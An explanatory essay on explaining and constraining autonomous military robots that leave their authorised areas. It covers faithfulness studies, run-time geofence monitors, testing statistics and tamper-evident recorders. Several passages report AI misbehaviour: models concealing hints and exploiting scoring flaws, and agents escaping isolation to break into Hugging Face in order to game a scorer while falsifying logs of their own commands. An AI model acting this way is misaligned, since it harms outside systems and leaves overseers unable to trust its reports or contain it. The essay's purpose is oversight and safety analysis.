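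Anyone with the planner can confirm all three explanations by redoing the sum. But one draws attention to the engineers who set the penalty, another to whoever set the value of the task, and the third to whoever chose the sensors. A maker who publishes only one of them is telling the truth but also influencing who gets the blame.

With a learned network, the smallest change that alters the action may be to a scatter of pixels, which nobody would accept as a reason. Changing one meaningful thing at a time and running the real system again is more informative. Langosco and colleagues did this in their maze, where the character usually chose the yellow gem over the red line, showing that colour counted for more than shape. Such tests give good evidence of what a network responds to, but they require a working copy of the system, a suitable set of situations and many runs, so the makers won't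 have an answer by the next morning.

A robot with a language-model planner can give an explanation within seconds when asked, but *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* cautions that such models can mimic human explanations instead of giving the actual ones. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) measured how often this happens. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured answer A. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the researchers checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek R1 39 per cent. The researchers also trained models on tasks where a flaw in the scoring rewarded wrong answers. The models learned to exploit the flaw almost every time, but in most of these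 tasks their reasoning mentioned it in under 2 per cent of cases.

Those models date from early 2025, and newer ones may do better. None of them was controlling a drone, either. But Lindsey and colleagues found the same gap by looking inside a model. Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 by estimating the rough size of the total along one internal path and working out its last digit along another. When asked how it got 95, it described the school method of carrying the one. If a drone's language model reports that it left the area to avoid a collision, investigators have a hypothesis to test, and it would be a mistake to accept it without other evidence.

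### How well do people explain themselves?

People also do poorly when asked to explain their own choices. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, asked shoppers to pick the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. None of them gave position as a reason, and when asked, nearly all denied that it had affected their choice.

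Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) went further in *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task*. Participants chose the more attractive of two photographed faces and then explained their choice with the picture in front of them. In some trials the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the face they had rejected. Participants detected no more than 26 per cent of these swaps. Some justified the choice they hadn't made by citing features, such as earrings, that only the rejected face had.

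So it seems unfair to demand a better explanation of a robot's actions than a captain can give of his own. Wood (2024), in *Explainable AI in the military domain*, argues that soldiers mostly don't need explanations. Anti-radiation missiles home in on enemy radar signals, and a soldier who knows when such a missile will and won't work can use it responsibly without being able to explain its every move. Wood thinks explanations are useful mainly to designers and troubleshooters, and could do harm if users assumed an explainable system was safe and watched it less carefully.

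This argument is persuasive for a robot in its usual conditions, but much weaker for conditions that nobody has tested. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, points out that a system with the wrong objective may still pass its tests. The CoinRun character, for example, would have had an excellent record of collecting coins until somebody moved the coin. Holland Michel, quoted by UNIDIR on the release of a later study, called the failure modes of autonomous systems "wide, inevitable and unforeseeable". If he is right, a test record is good evidence of how a robot will behave in the situations tested, but not in those an enemy will arrange.

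The comparison with people also leaves out most of the ways armies investigate a person's actions. Besides checking the captain's account against other people's, a board of inquiry can ask other captains what they would have done. Those officers have eyes and training much like hers, so their answers suggest what she may have responded to. Investigators know far less about what a network might have responded to in the same picture.

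Wood's argument doesn't excuse makers from explaining why a robot crossed its boundary. He grants that troubleshooters need explanations, and after such a failure the makers are troubleshooters. The group Article 36 goes further and argues for a legal requirement of "explicability", which would prohibit some kinds of system altogether, even if they had performed well in every test.

### Judgement in place of explanation

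Wood and Rebera, writing in July 2026, propose relying on the judgement of the person who decides whether to send the robot. They start from the view that a commander should prefer a deterministic machine or direct human action unless an opaque system would clearly be an improvement.

They treat judgement as a limited resource that fatigue, stress and too many decisions use up. Suppose a commander can manage the present threats but expects to be overwhelmed if the enemy opens another front. If her staff have no spare capacity and simpler machines can't take on enough of the work, she may give an opaque system a task, preferably a narrow one such as launching interceptors at incoming missiles. If she only partly understands how the system works, she should limit where and when it operates. If she has no idea what mistakes it might make, she shouldn't use it. Superiors should take the decision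 away from officers who lack the judgement to make it.

The proposal's merit is that it directs effort to where it can still prevent harm. But it asks commanders to know what mistakes a system might make, and Wood and Rebera themselves say that opacity can leave users unaware of what mistakes are possible. Testing reveals only some of them. Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields* illustrates this with a camera that mistakes trees for civilians. Soldiers can watch for that error if it appeared in testing, but otherwise they have no reason to doubt the machine until after it has fired.

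Wood and Rebera imagine a commander's judgement as a meter that runs from 100 down to 0 during the day. They hold that she should finish close to 0 if she has delegated correctly, and that finishing with much more means she delegated too much. But a departure can happen at any hour, and if one happened at the end of such a day, she would have almost no judgement left to respond to it.

They also hope that operators can get to know an opaque system as a handler knows a dog, by learning the signs that it is near its limits. This is plausible as long as the system stays the same. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025), three language models played out 90 simulated crises. LLaMA-3.1 chose an average of 3.47 strikes on civilian targets per simulation, and Gemini-2.5 chose 0.90. These were older, off-the-shelf models in a made-up conflict, so the figures don't describe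 any army's software, but they suggest that an operator who had spent months learning one model's habits could be badly wrong about its replacement.

A less demanding option is to build a robot that can do less. A developer interviewed for *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems* (2019) had removed functions from a system to make it more predictable. It then produced fewer unexplained results, and the team had so far been able to explain all the faulty ones. One developer's account is weak evidence, and a robot with fewer abilities has less of the freedom that was the reason for building it.

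## What is it worth when a maker says the reasons will become clear in time?

Suppose the patrol boat leaves its authorised area at 2.10 in the morning and returns 40 minutes later. The navy asks why, and the maker replies that the reasons will become clear in time. Nobody appears to have recorded the maker of an armed robot giving exactly this answer, but it is easy to give when engineers don't yet know the cause. The maker could mean at least four things, and each would need different evidence.

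### What the maker may mean

Usually, the maker means that an investigation is under way. The claim is often honest, since even the Fire Scout's flight took weeks to explain. A maker who is investigating can say who is leading the work, which recordings they have secured, and whether other boats with the same software are still going out. If engineers have already wiped the boat's memory for its next patrol, there is probably no serious investigation.

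The maker may instead believe that the boat detected something people had missed, such as a vessel without lights. A sensor recording from before 2.10 showing the vessel would support this, along with a planner's log showing that the detection changed the choice of route. A shore radar record of the same vessel would also help. Without such evidence the maker is guessing, and a maker who already has it has little reason to wait unless the recordings are secret.

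Or the maker may expect later events to justify the crossing, for example if police catch smugglers in that stretch of water the following week. To take this seriously, the navy would need a written forecast now of what should happen, by when, and what would count as failure. It would also need an estimate of what would have happened if the boat had not crossed.

Finally, the company may want to avoid saying anything a court could use against it. Outsiders seldom get direct proof of this, but they may notice that the company repeats one sentence for months or releases favourable facts faster than others. A company that fears a lawsuit may also be investigating properly, so its caution doesn't show that it has nothing to report.

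The navy can't tell from the reply which of these the maker means. It also can't prove the reply false, because if a year passes without a reason, the maker can say it needs more time. Setting a date helps, but the maker could meet the deadline by publishing something uninformative, such as an animation of the boat's route.

A useful promise would also specify a record, such as "By 1 March we will publish the planner's log from 2.00 to 2.15 and show whether a detection changed the route." The navy then learns something even if the date passes without a log, the log turns out to be missing, or it shows no detection.

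### Move 37

The best case for patience comes from the board game Go. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI company DeepMind, played five games in Seoul against Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players. On the 37th move of the second game, it placed a stone where hardly any expert would have. One commentator thought it was a mistake. Fan Hui, a European champion who had advised the AlphaGo team, was puzzled for about ten seconds before he saw how the stone connected with the others on the board.

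AlphaGo won that game and took the match 4–1. Google put the chance of a human playing the move at 1 in 10,000. Fan Hui, quoted by Google Arts & Culture, later said the move came from a way of playing free of human tradition and teaching, which had also helped human players think differently.

So experts can be wrong about a strange choice, and this can become clear later. But the 1 in 10,000 figure measures how unusual the move was, not how good it was. A terrible move could be just as rare. Google gives the same odds for Lee's 78th move in the fourth game, which led to AlphaGo's only defeat.

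People also remember the strange moves that worked. In 1997 IBM's chess computer Deep Blue made an odd move near the end of its first game against the world champion, Garry Kasparov, who took it for deep strategy. According to The Conversation's *Twenty years on from Deep Blue vs Kasparov*, one of the computer's designers later said that a glitch had stopped it from selecting a move it had analysed, so it played a random one. If the designer is right, even a world champion saw strategy in a random move. Kasparov won that game but lost the match, though it is speculation that the move unsettled him enough to cause the loss. IBM released the detailed logs only after it had decommissioned the machine.

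### Why a boundary is different from a Go board

Go has fixed rules, everything that matters to the result is on the board, and both players know at the end who has won. Move 37 was also legal, so a closer parallel would be the patrol boat leaving its patrol line to wait beside a channel buoy inside its authorised area. That might puzzle its commander and turn out to be clever. A boat that crosses the boundary of that area has broken one of the rules of its task.

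The boundary may also exist for reasons unrelated to the robot's goal. Perhaps the officer who drew it knew that navy divers were working in the next bay, or that a neutral country's waters began there. If the boat crosses the boundary and reports 30 vessels instead of the 12 it would have seen from inside, it has done its task better, but that doesn't justify endangering the divers.

The maker's engineers may not know about the divers either, especially if the dive is secret. They can explain what the software computed, but only someone who knows why the boundary was there can judge whether crossing it was justified. That person will sometimes approve, as most commanders would if the boat had crossed to avoid a ferry, and will sometimes find that the boundary itself was a mistake.

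### How much a good story adds

Once people know how something ended, they tend to think it was easier to foresee than it was, which psychologists call hindsight bias. Outcome bias is the related tendency to judge a decision by its result instead of by what the decision-maker could have known at the time. Both biases help a maker who waits to explain a robot's action. If police do catch smugglers near the boat's position, the crossing will look shrewd, and engineers going back through the recordings will notice the faint radar echoes that fit.

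An illustrative calculation shows how little this should persuade the navy. Suppose 5 of 100 unexplained departures had a sound reason, meaning one that a commander who knew the boundary's purpose would have accepted on the information available at the time. Suppose also that engineers looking for an explanation afterwards can find a plausible story for all 5, and for 40 per cent of the other 95, which is 38. Only 5 of the 43 departures with a plausible story, or about 12 per cent, would then have had a sound reason.

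Now suppose the robots keep a record before they act, such as a log of detections and scored routes, and the record matches the maker's explanation in 90 per cent of the sound cases and 2 per cent of the others. On average, 4.5 sound departures and 1.9 others will have a matching record, so a match raises the chance of a sound reason to 4.5 / 6.4, or about 70 per cent.

The same calculation applies to a good result. If 95 per cent of sound crossings end well, and 80 per cent of unsound ones do too because most risks come to nothing, then a good result hardly changes the estimate of whether a crossing was sound.

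| Evidence | Sound departures with it (of 5) | Other departures with it (of 95) | Chance of a sound reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 95 | 5% |
| The crossing ended well | 4.75 | 76 | 6% |
| A plausible story found afterwards | 5 | 38 | 12% |
| A matching record made before the act | 4.5 | 1.9 | 70% |

The general rule is

odds afterwards = odds before × P(evidence | sound) / P(evidence | not sound)

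Before this evidence, the odds that there was a sound reason are 5 to 95, or 1 to 19. A story multiplies them by 1 / 0.4, or 2.5, and a matching record multiplies them by 0.9 / 0.02, or 45. Evidence raises the odds more when it seldom turns up without a sound reason.

The promise that reasons will become clear "in time" is therefore worth less than it sounds. Given a year instead of a week, engineers might find plausible stories for 80 per cent of the unsound departures, and finding a story would then leave the chance of a sound reason at about 6 per cent. Extra time is useful when they spend it recovering and testing records. But a matching record is much weaker evidence if the maker can search thousands of log entries for anything that fits. If that raises false matches from 2 to 20 per cent, the chance of a sound reason given a match falls from 70 per cent to about 19. The maker therefore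 has another reason to name the record, and what it should contain, before looking.

The result also depends on the starting figure of 5 in 100. If half of a maker's past departures had turned out to have sound reasons, a plausible story would raise the chance to about 71 per cent. A maker can earn that trust by publishing the outcome of every past case. If it publishes only its successes, nobody can work out the proportion.

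### A delivery robot at a police scene

On 15 June 2026 a delivery robot called Dot drove into the scene of a suspected weapons incident that police were handling in Chandler, Arizona. Geo News (2026) reported that it ignored warnings to turn back. Police had to contact its owner, the food-delivery company DoorDash, which sent a technician to take it away in a truck. A spokesperson reportedly said that the robot had done exactly what it was trained to do, and had stopped and waited safely while the authorities managed the scene.

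The company's answer explains why the robot stopped but not why it entered. Police wanted it out, and it had stopped inside. "It did what it was trained to do" is also a weak defence of any learning machine, since the CoinRun character, too, was doing what it had learned in training.

La Nación's *¡Salí de ahí!* includes another part of the company's statement, in which DoorDash said it was still investigating and would share more as it learned more. The company had thus announced that the robot behaved as intended before it finished investigating. Both claims could be true if DoorDash meant only that the robot stopped as intended. But in the quoted statement, DoorDash gave no date for sharing more and named no record it would share, so nobody could say when it had broken its promise.

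Dot's behaviour may have an ordinary explanation. La Nación recalls that an Uber Eats delivery robot entered a taped-off crime scene in Los Angeles in 2022, and concludes that it was not programmed to recognise police tape. Dot may have had a similar gap. The police had closed the area at short notice, much as a commander might shrink an authorised area after a robot has left, and perhaps Dot's software had not been updated. This explanation is also only plausible. To test it, DoorDash could release the robot's camera footage and a record of how its software classified the police perimeter.

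### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 a much more serious incident led to a much better explanation. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of software agents, which are programs built on its AI models that carry out long tasks by themselves. It had meant to keep them isolated from each other and from the internet, but they got out, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Although the agents were not robots, they had left the place where their makers had authorised them to work, without any human ordering them to.

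OpenAI did not know at first who was responsible for the attack on Hugging Face. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company contacted Hugging Face on 17 July only as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On 20 July, OpenAI found evidence that its agents were responsible.

The next day OpenAI (2026) said in a preliminary account that "all evidence suggests" the agents had been fixed on solving their test, and that they had broken in to get the solutions. It promised more details when the investigation was complete, but gave no date. On 29 July it made a commitment that was easier to check, saying that two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, would examine the agents' behaviour and publish their findings and the terms of their work.

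The reports came out on 26 August, about six weeks after the break-in. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI's offices. The investigators had more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged on an improvised message board, and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and the reasoning they wrote out as they worked. These records dated from the time of the attack, so the investigators could check a proposed motive against what the agents had written and done before and during it.

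The records did not support OpenAI's first account of the motive. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had found a way to produce the answers to their test. They went into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, so that they could make the answers look honestly earned. OpenAI's first explanation was plausible, and without the transcripts it might have gone uncorrected.

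The two sides still differ in emphasis. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) continues to call looking up solutions online a primary driver of the incident. But it acknowledges that most of the agents already had the right answer and kept going because they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained it. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so attacking another company did not raise the agents' scores.

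The investigators found a reason that fitted the records, but it rested on a false assumption, so it would be wrong to say that the machines had seen something people missed. Finding out why a machine acted can make its action look worse. Some agents had noted that the attack was probably outside their task. One wrote that it was "arguably unauthorized" and then gave the goal as grounds for continuing.

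### What the investigators could not settle

Wijk and colleagues estimate that their records covered a little over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the message board. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts, agents had falsified the record of some of their own commands. The investigators found only small falsifications that were easy to spot, but they could not rule out more successful attempts.

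There was also far too much for three people to read, so they gave much of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack, and spent roughly $400,000 on computing for it. Those agents made mistakes, and the investigators say they might not have noticed if the agents had misled them. An agent's written reasoning also doesn't fully explain what caused its behaviour, although the investigators could compare it with messages and actions.

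The investigators' remit did not cover how the agents came to behave this way. OpenAI offers a partial answer from its own records. During a training run that contributed to the main model, the agents increasingly probed their surroundings for ways to cheat, and training reinforced the habit. The company says only that this "may have contributed" to the agents' behaviour.

Hindsight makes it harder to judge whether OpenAI should have acted sooner. One of its teams noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders handling a related security problem in early July did not grasp what this meant. Forlini quotes the company's admission that "with the benefit of hindsight" some early signals could have prompted an earlier response. Those signals look obvious now that we know about the break-in, and a fair judgement would also count the odd incidents that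 OpenAI's staff saw that spring and were right to ignore. However, because the team noticed the behaviour at the time, hindsight does not excuse the company's failure to pass the warning on.

A military robot's maker would find it hard to match this investigation, because the agents worked in text on computers that stored much of what they did. A patrol boat steered by a trained neural network produces no written reasoning, and its recordings may be lost if it sinks.

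OpenAI also controlled the terms. It chose the period under review, agreed on the list of questions, and could remove any information that was not already public. The investigators took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models. They state that, except where they say otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. A commenter on the LessWrong forum's copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* called the terms extremely restrictive. The commenter wanted the access and editorial independence of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US air crashes, and a law to compel companies that refuse. The investigators still publicly contradicted OpenAI about the motive. But OpenAI had chosen to let them in, and a company with more to hide could have refused them access.

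## Can the robot be kept inside its area and made to leave a usable record?

METR and Redwood could correct OpenAI's first account of the Hugging Face break-in because the agents' messages had survived. A patrol boat will leave comparable evidence only if engineers fit a recorder before it sails. They can also fit a run-time monitor that overrides the boat when it is about to cross its boundary.

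### How a run-time monitor works

Nobody can check a planner with millions of learned weights line by line. A program that only has to work out whether a point lies inside a shape can be short enough to verify. Young, Dill and colleagues, in *SAFEGUARD*, describe a device of this kind that NASA built for small drones. It works separately from the autopilot:

1. Before the flight, an operator loads the boundary as a list of corner points, along with a few figures for how the drone moves.
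2. The device calculates its position from GPS and from a second source, a network of small radio transmitters on the ground.
3. It predicts the greatest distance, ε, that the drone could still travel if its power were cut now. This distance grows with speed.
4. At a distance of ρ × ε from the boundary, where ρ is a number above 1 that the operator can adjust, the device warns the autopilot, which can still turn away.
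5. At a distance of ε, the device assumes that the autopilot has failed. It triggers a separate mechanism that may land the drone, open a parachute or cut the motors.

In one test, the NASA team sent an eight-rotor drone at 8 metres a second along a 200-metre route that ran into a closed zone above a road junction. The device gave its warning and the drone moved back. It then tried the route twice more, with the same result. When the team made the autopilot ignore all commands, the drone flew on until the device forced it to land short of the zone. In other flights, the device only logged its signals while the drone crossed a boundary repeatedly, and the team found no false alarms or missed detections.

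The attempts repeated because the device blocked the movement without changing the flight plan. A planner may keep sending the robot back to the boundary unless it receives a signal that the route is closed.

Where the monitor runs also matters. The monitor in *Monitoring Unmanned Aircraft* (2024) estimates the time left before a breach, but it runs in the ground station and communicates with a remote pilot, so it would be no use to a robot that had lost its link.

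### Stopping in time

Suppose a ground robot is driving straight at its boundary at 10 metres a second. Its monitor and brakes take half a second to respond, and it then slows by 4 metres per second every second. The distance it needs is

v × t + v² / 2a = 10 × 0.5 + 10² / (2 × 4) = 5 + 12.5 = 17.5 metres

plus an allowance for position error. With a standard error of 10 metres, keeping the risk at any one moment to 1 in 1,000 takes another 31 metres, so the monitor has to act about 48 metres from the line. At 20 metres a second, the stopping distance alone is 60 metres. If mud halves the braking, the robot needs 30 metres even at the original speed.

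Braking hard at the last possible moment is a crude way to obey a boundary. Many engineers use a barrier condition instead, which slows the approach gradually. Let *h* be the safe margin, meaning the distance to the boundary minus the stopping distance and the allowance for position error. The condition is

dh/dt ≥ −γh

This means the safe margin may shrink no faster than a set multiple, γ, of its present size. If γ is 0.5 per second, a margin of 20 metres may shrink by up to 10 metres a second, and a margin of 2 metres by only 1 metre a second. The margin can keep shrinking but can't fall below h(0) × e^(−γt), which never reaches zero. *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) gives the general form, in which any function that is zero at zero and rises with *h* can replace γh. It also notes that the condition works from outside the area. If a gust pushes the robot over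 the line, *h* becomes negative and the condition requires it to rise, which brings the robot back.

At each moment, the monitor changes the planner's command only as much as needed to satisfy the condition. When the robot is far from the boundary, the monitor usually changes nothing.

The definition of *h* has to include the stopping distance. If *h* were only the distance to the line, a robot 20 metres away and moving at 10 metres a second would have to brake at 5 metres per second per second to meet the condition, and this robot can brake at only 4.

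### A fighter that would not cross the line

A fighter jet can't stop in mid-air, so its fallback has to be a turn. The radius of a level turn is V² / (g tan φ), where V is the speed, g is gravity and φ is the angle of bank. At 200 metres a second and 60 degrees of bank, the radius is about 2.4 kilometres. If the jet is flying straight at the edge of its area, a monitor has to act at least that far from the edge.

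In September 2024, Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested a monitor on a modified F-16 with the US Air Force's Test Pilot School. Their software kept predicting what would happen if the jet began a 180-degree turn at once, and calculated the remaining margin *h* from the result. It then mixed two sets of commands:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × turning command, with λ = e^(−βh)

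Far inside the area, λ is close to 0 and the pilot flies normally. At the edge of the safe region, λ reaches 1 and the software has full control. The number β sets how early the change begins.

The pilot had instructions to try to break the limits. In one test he spent about 25 seconds trying to roll towards the forbidden airspace while the jet flew along its edge. The monitor completed all 14 test points in five flights, and the jet never crossed the geographical boundary. The jet did slightly exceed its g-force limit, because the real controls responded in a more complicated way than the software's model of them. An earlier version of the monitor stopped a small drone flying at over 100 kilometres an hour before it reached a vertical fence.

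These results are impressive, especially against a pilot who was trying to get out. But the guarantee holds only as far as the model matches the aircraft, and the model ignored wind. Fourteen successes are also statistically compatible with a failure rate as high as 19 per cent. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) describes how the F-16 hands control to a safety pilot when it exceeds certain limits, and an uncrewed robot has no such person on board. Singletary also runs a company that develops safety software for robots.

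Some basic behaviours of military ground robots still can't be guaranteed. The French Army runs a challenge in which people in a vehicle work with several robots in the field. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026), a workshop report, lists open questions from the challenge, including how to guarantee that a robot will stop and warn its operator when it can't find a way through, and that it will retrace its path when communication fails.

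### What a monitor cannot prevent

A monitor with a false position will enforce the boundary in the wrong place. NASA's second position source helps, but an army can't install transmitters on ground that the enemy holds, and the enemy could jam them anyway. Comparing the satellite position with one estimated from compass and speed catches only large errors. If the monitor allows for 175 metres of compass drift, it will also miss a 175-metre shift in the satellite position caused by the enemy. Research such as *Safety Under State Uncertainty* (2025) aims to make barrier conditions hold when the robot's estimates are uncertain, but an enemy who can choose the size of the error can exceed any fixed margin.

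The fallback may itself be dangerous. In the sequence NASA lists for its device, the drone stops and looks for another route, makes an emergency landing if that fails, and loses power as a last resort. In *DesCert* (2022), a drone that breaches its fence must get back inside by a set margin within five seconds, or it lands and reports its position. These rules are sensible over a research campus, but in combat a ground robot that stops may be in full view of enemy guns, and the enemy may capture the payload of a drone that lands. An enemy can also trigger the fallback on purpose. If a robot stops whenever its position sources disagree, a jammer can halt it on a road that the enemy's artillery already covers.

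A monitor that chose among fallbacks according to the danger would need cameras, recognition software and something like a planner to assess that danger, which would make it too complex to verify.

The boundary may also be wrong. System failures often come from incorrect or incomplete requirements rather than coding errors, according to *Stream Runtime Monitoring on UAS* (2018). If the planner and the monitor load the same faulty mission file, both will use the wrong boundary and the monitor won't detect the error. Two people can independently enter the boundary from the written order and compare the results, which should catch most typing mistakes but not an order that names the wrong bay.

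Changing the boundary during a mission is harder. NASA's device receives its boundary before take-off, so a commander who shrinks the area an hour later can't update it. Accepting changes by radio would solve this, but an enemy could then try to send a false boundary, so the monitor would need a way to authenticate each change.

A monitor that limits where a robot goes doesn't limit where it shoots. A robot 50 metres inside the boundary of its area can hit people well outside it unless a separate limit covers its direction of fire.

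### What testing can prove

Suppose a robot leaves its area on a fraction *p* of its missions, and that each mission is independent of the others. The chance of *n* missions without a departure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper limit is the value of *p* that would make such a clean run only 5 per cent likely:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

After 300 clean missions, the upper limit on the chance that a robot leaves its area during a mission is about 1 per cent. If 40 robots go out in a night and each has a 1 per cent chance of leaving, the chance that at least one does is 33 per cent. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean missions, or 300 days of daily missions by 100 robots. If one departure occurs during that time, the total needed rises to about 47,000 missions.

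The calculation also holds only if the test missions resemble the real ones. Thirty thousand trips across a quiet training ground are little evidence of how the robot will behave on a road under jamming. If 300 missions are only 30 situations run ten times each, and the software does the same thing every time, the evidence is closer to that from 30 missions, and the upper limit is nearly 10 per cent.

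A record that is too coarse can make a monitor look better than it is. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) shows that a log that counts failures without giving their type can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when assessors try to use it cautiously. The type matters because a false alarm stops the robot needlessly, while a miss lets it leave its area. In the paper's hypothetical example, a self-driving car's monitor makes 50,000 decisions, with two false alarms and two misses, so it is right 99.992 per cent of the time. But if only 500 of those decisions called for an intervention, the monitor missed 1 in 250 of the cases it was there to catch.

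When a monitor stops a robot, it leaves another gap in the evidence, because nobody sees whether the robot would have crossed the boundary. Salako and Muhammad describe simulating what would have happened, using the data recorded before the intervention, though the answer depends on the simulation.

Assessors may need fewer missions if they already have good grounds for confidence. In one method, described in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019), they make a limited claim, such as being 80 per cent sure that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000, and then use the most pessimistic assumptions that fit it. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) found that strong prior confidence could bring the required testing for self-driving cars down to a feasible amount. NASA's team had good grounds for confidence in its boundary-detection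 software because it had checked the software with mathematical proof. Equally good grounds are much harder to find for a learned planner.

### Why an update weakens the evidence

*Safety Case Templates* also holds that test results support a claim about reliability only if the tests used the version of the software that the claim is about. This matters more when a network is retrained than when an update changes the colour of a warning light, because retraining can change behaviour that nobody meant to change, and engineers can't easily tell which behaviours have stayed the same.

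*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) offers a way to carry forward some of the evidence from earlier missions if assessors can justify a belief about how the old and new versions' failure rates compare. That belief is hard to justify for a retrained network. An army that treats each version as new, updates its robots monthly and runs 500 missions between updates can never show a failure rate below about 0.6 per cent by counting missions without a failure.

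A separate monitor helps because engineers can retrain the planner without changing the monitor. But the monitor may have to act more often with the new planner. Suppose it fails once in every 1,000 times it has to act. If the old planner required the monitor to act on one mission in 100, the robot would leave its area about once in 100,000 missions. A new planner that required it to act once on every mission would raise that to about once in 1,000. Engineers should therefore count how often the monitor intervenes after each update, even if no robot leaves its area.

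### What the recorder should store

Airliners have carried flight recorders since 1958, and modern recorders log more than 1,000 quantities. A recorder for a self-directing robot also has to record the choices its software made.

| What to record | What investigators can find out |
|---|---|
| Sensor inputs, with exact times | What the robot could have detected |
| Position estimate, with each source's own reading | Whether the robot was outside on its own map, and whether the sources disagreed |
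| Plans considered, with their scores, penalties and deletions | Whether the planner picked a route over the line, and what would have changed the choice |
| Boundary in force in the planner and the monitor, with every change | Whether the data matched the order |
| Software version, including learned weights | Which program to rerun |
| Operator commands and the state of the radio link | Whether a person ordered the movement, or an order failed to arrive |
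| Warnings and overrides by the monitor | Whether the monitor acted, and how early |

If a learned policy doesn't score plans, the third row will be empty, so the sensor inputs and the exact weights matter even more.

*An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) proposes a draft open standard for data recorders in robots that deal with people. Data flows only from the robot to the recorder, so the recorder can't affect the robot's behaviour. The design is a good start, but a military buyer would need to make it stricter. The draft requires little beyond times and checksums in the records of the robot's operation. Sensor readings and the field for a decision and its reason are optional, so a manufacturer could comply and still leave investigators with almost nothing.

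The draft also has the recorder overwrite its oldest entries when it is full. If the patrol boat crosses its boundary at 2.10 and returns 40 minutes later, a recorder that holds 30 minutes of data will have overwritten the crossing by then. The monitor should therefore lock the preceding ten minutes or so of data whenever it issues a warning. It should do the same when a position source fails, in case the boat is already outside its area and its software hasn't detected it.

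Video takes up most of the storage. Logging 10,000 routes a second at 20 bytes each takes under 6 gigabytes over an eight-hour night, about a thousandth of what one uncompressed camera produces. A maker can't reasonably cite lack of storage as a reason to leave out the scores.

The recorder needs protection against alteration as well. Winfield and colleagues specify a checksum, a short number computed from each record, but of a non-cryptographic kind. It will reveal accidental damage, but anyone who edits a record on purpose can compute a matching new one. A stronger design links the records with a cryptographic hash, a fingerprint for which nobody can feasibly find a second matching record:

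Hₖ = hash(record k, Hₖ₋₁)

Changing one record changes every fingerprint after it. The maker could still rebuild the whole chain, so the robot should regularly send its latest fingerprint to someone outside the company. A fingerprint of 32 bytes is small enough to send over a poor radio link.

This proves that nobody changed the record later, but not that the record was true when the robot made it. Some of the agents in the Hugging Face break-in falsified the log of their own commands. The recorder should therefore take its data directly from the sensors, radio and motors wherever it can, rather than from the planner.

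An army may also be reluctant to let a robot carry a full record into enemy territory. If the enemy captures the robot, encryption protects the record's contents, but the army still loses them. The robot could transmit a brief summary of its position and chosen plan while it has a link, so the army would have at least something to examine if the robot never returned.

### What the limits cost

The margins take up a larger share of a small area than of a large one. A robot that needs 48 metres to stop safely can travel at full speed in any direction within about 82 per cent of a square 1 kilometre across, but only about 27 per cent of a square 200 metres across. In the smaller square, slowing to 2 metres a second raises the usable share to 46 per cent. Most of the remaining loss comes from position error, so a better receiver may give the robot more room than better brakes would.

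The F-16 tests showed a similar trade-off. The monitor began to act fairly far above the minimum altitude, and the jet bobbed up and down when the pilot kept pushing towards that altitude. Singletary and colleagues could have reduced the bobbing by giving the software more control near the limit, but they chose to leave more control with the pilot.

Some people would argue that a tightly limited robot can't serve the purpose it was built for. Armies want self-directing robots because nobody can foresee every situation, and that includes whoever draws the robot's boundary. Sooner or later the only safe road for a robot carrying a wounded soldier will run outside the boundary, and a monitor will keep the robot off that road.

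The argument is right about such cases, but it wrongly assumes that limiting where a robot can go also dictates what it does there. The vehicles at Fort Knox had to stay in a corridor and still found their own way around ruts and trees that nobody had listed. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* observes that most deployed autonomous systems work within significant constraints, often chosen deliberately to make deployment feasible and safe. The ability to choose a route keeps much of its usefulness inside a boundary if the area contains more than one route worth taking. The argument is stronger for a robot whose job is to follow something that can leave the area.

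Commanders can sometimes reduce the conflict by planning for exceptions. Civil drone operators surround the normal operating area with a contingency volume, where a drone may manoeuvre if something goes wrong. An army could similarly add a second strip of ground that the robot may enter only to avoid a collision or evacuate a casualty. Other units would have to keep their fire out of that strip all day, even if the robot never used it.

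A commander may also want to switch off the monitor in an emergency. There is good reason to allow this, since the person on the spot may know that the boundary is wrong. But the robot should accept the command only from someone with the authority to give it, and the recorder should store that person's identity, the time and the boundary in force.

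## Who answers for what the robot did?

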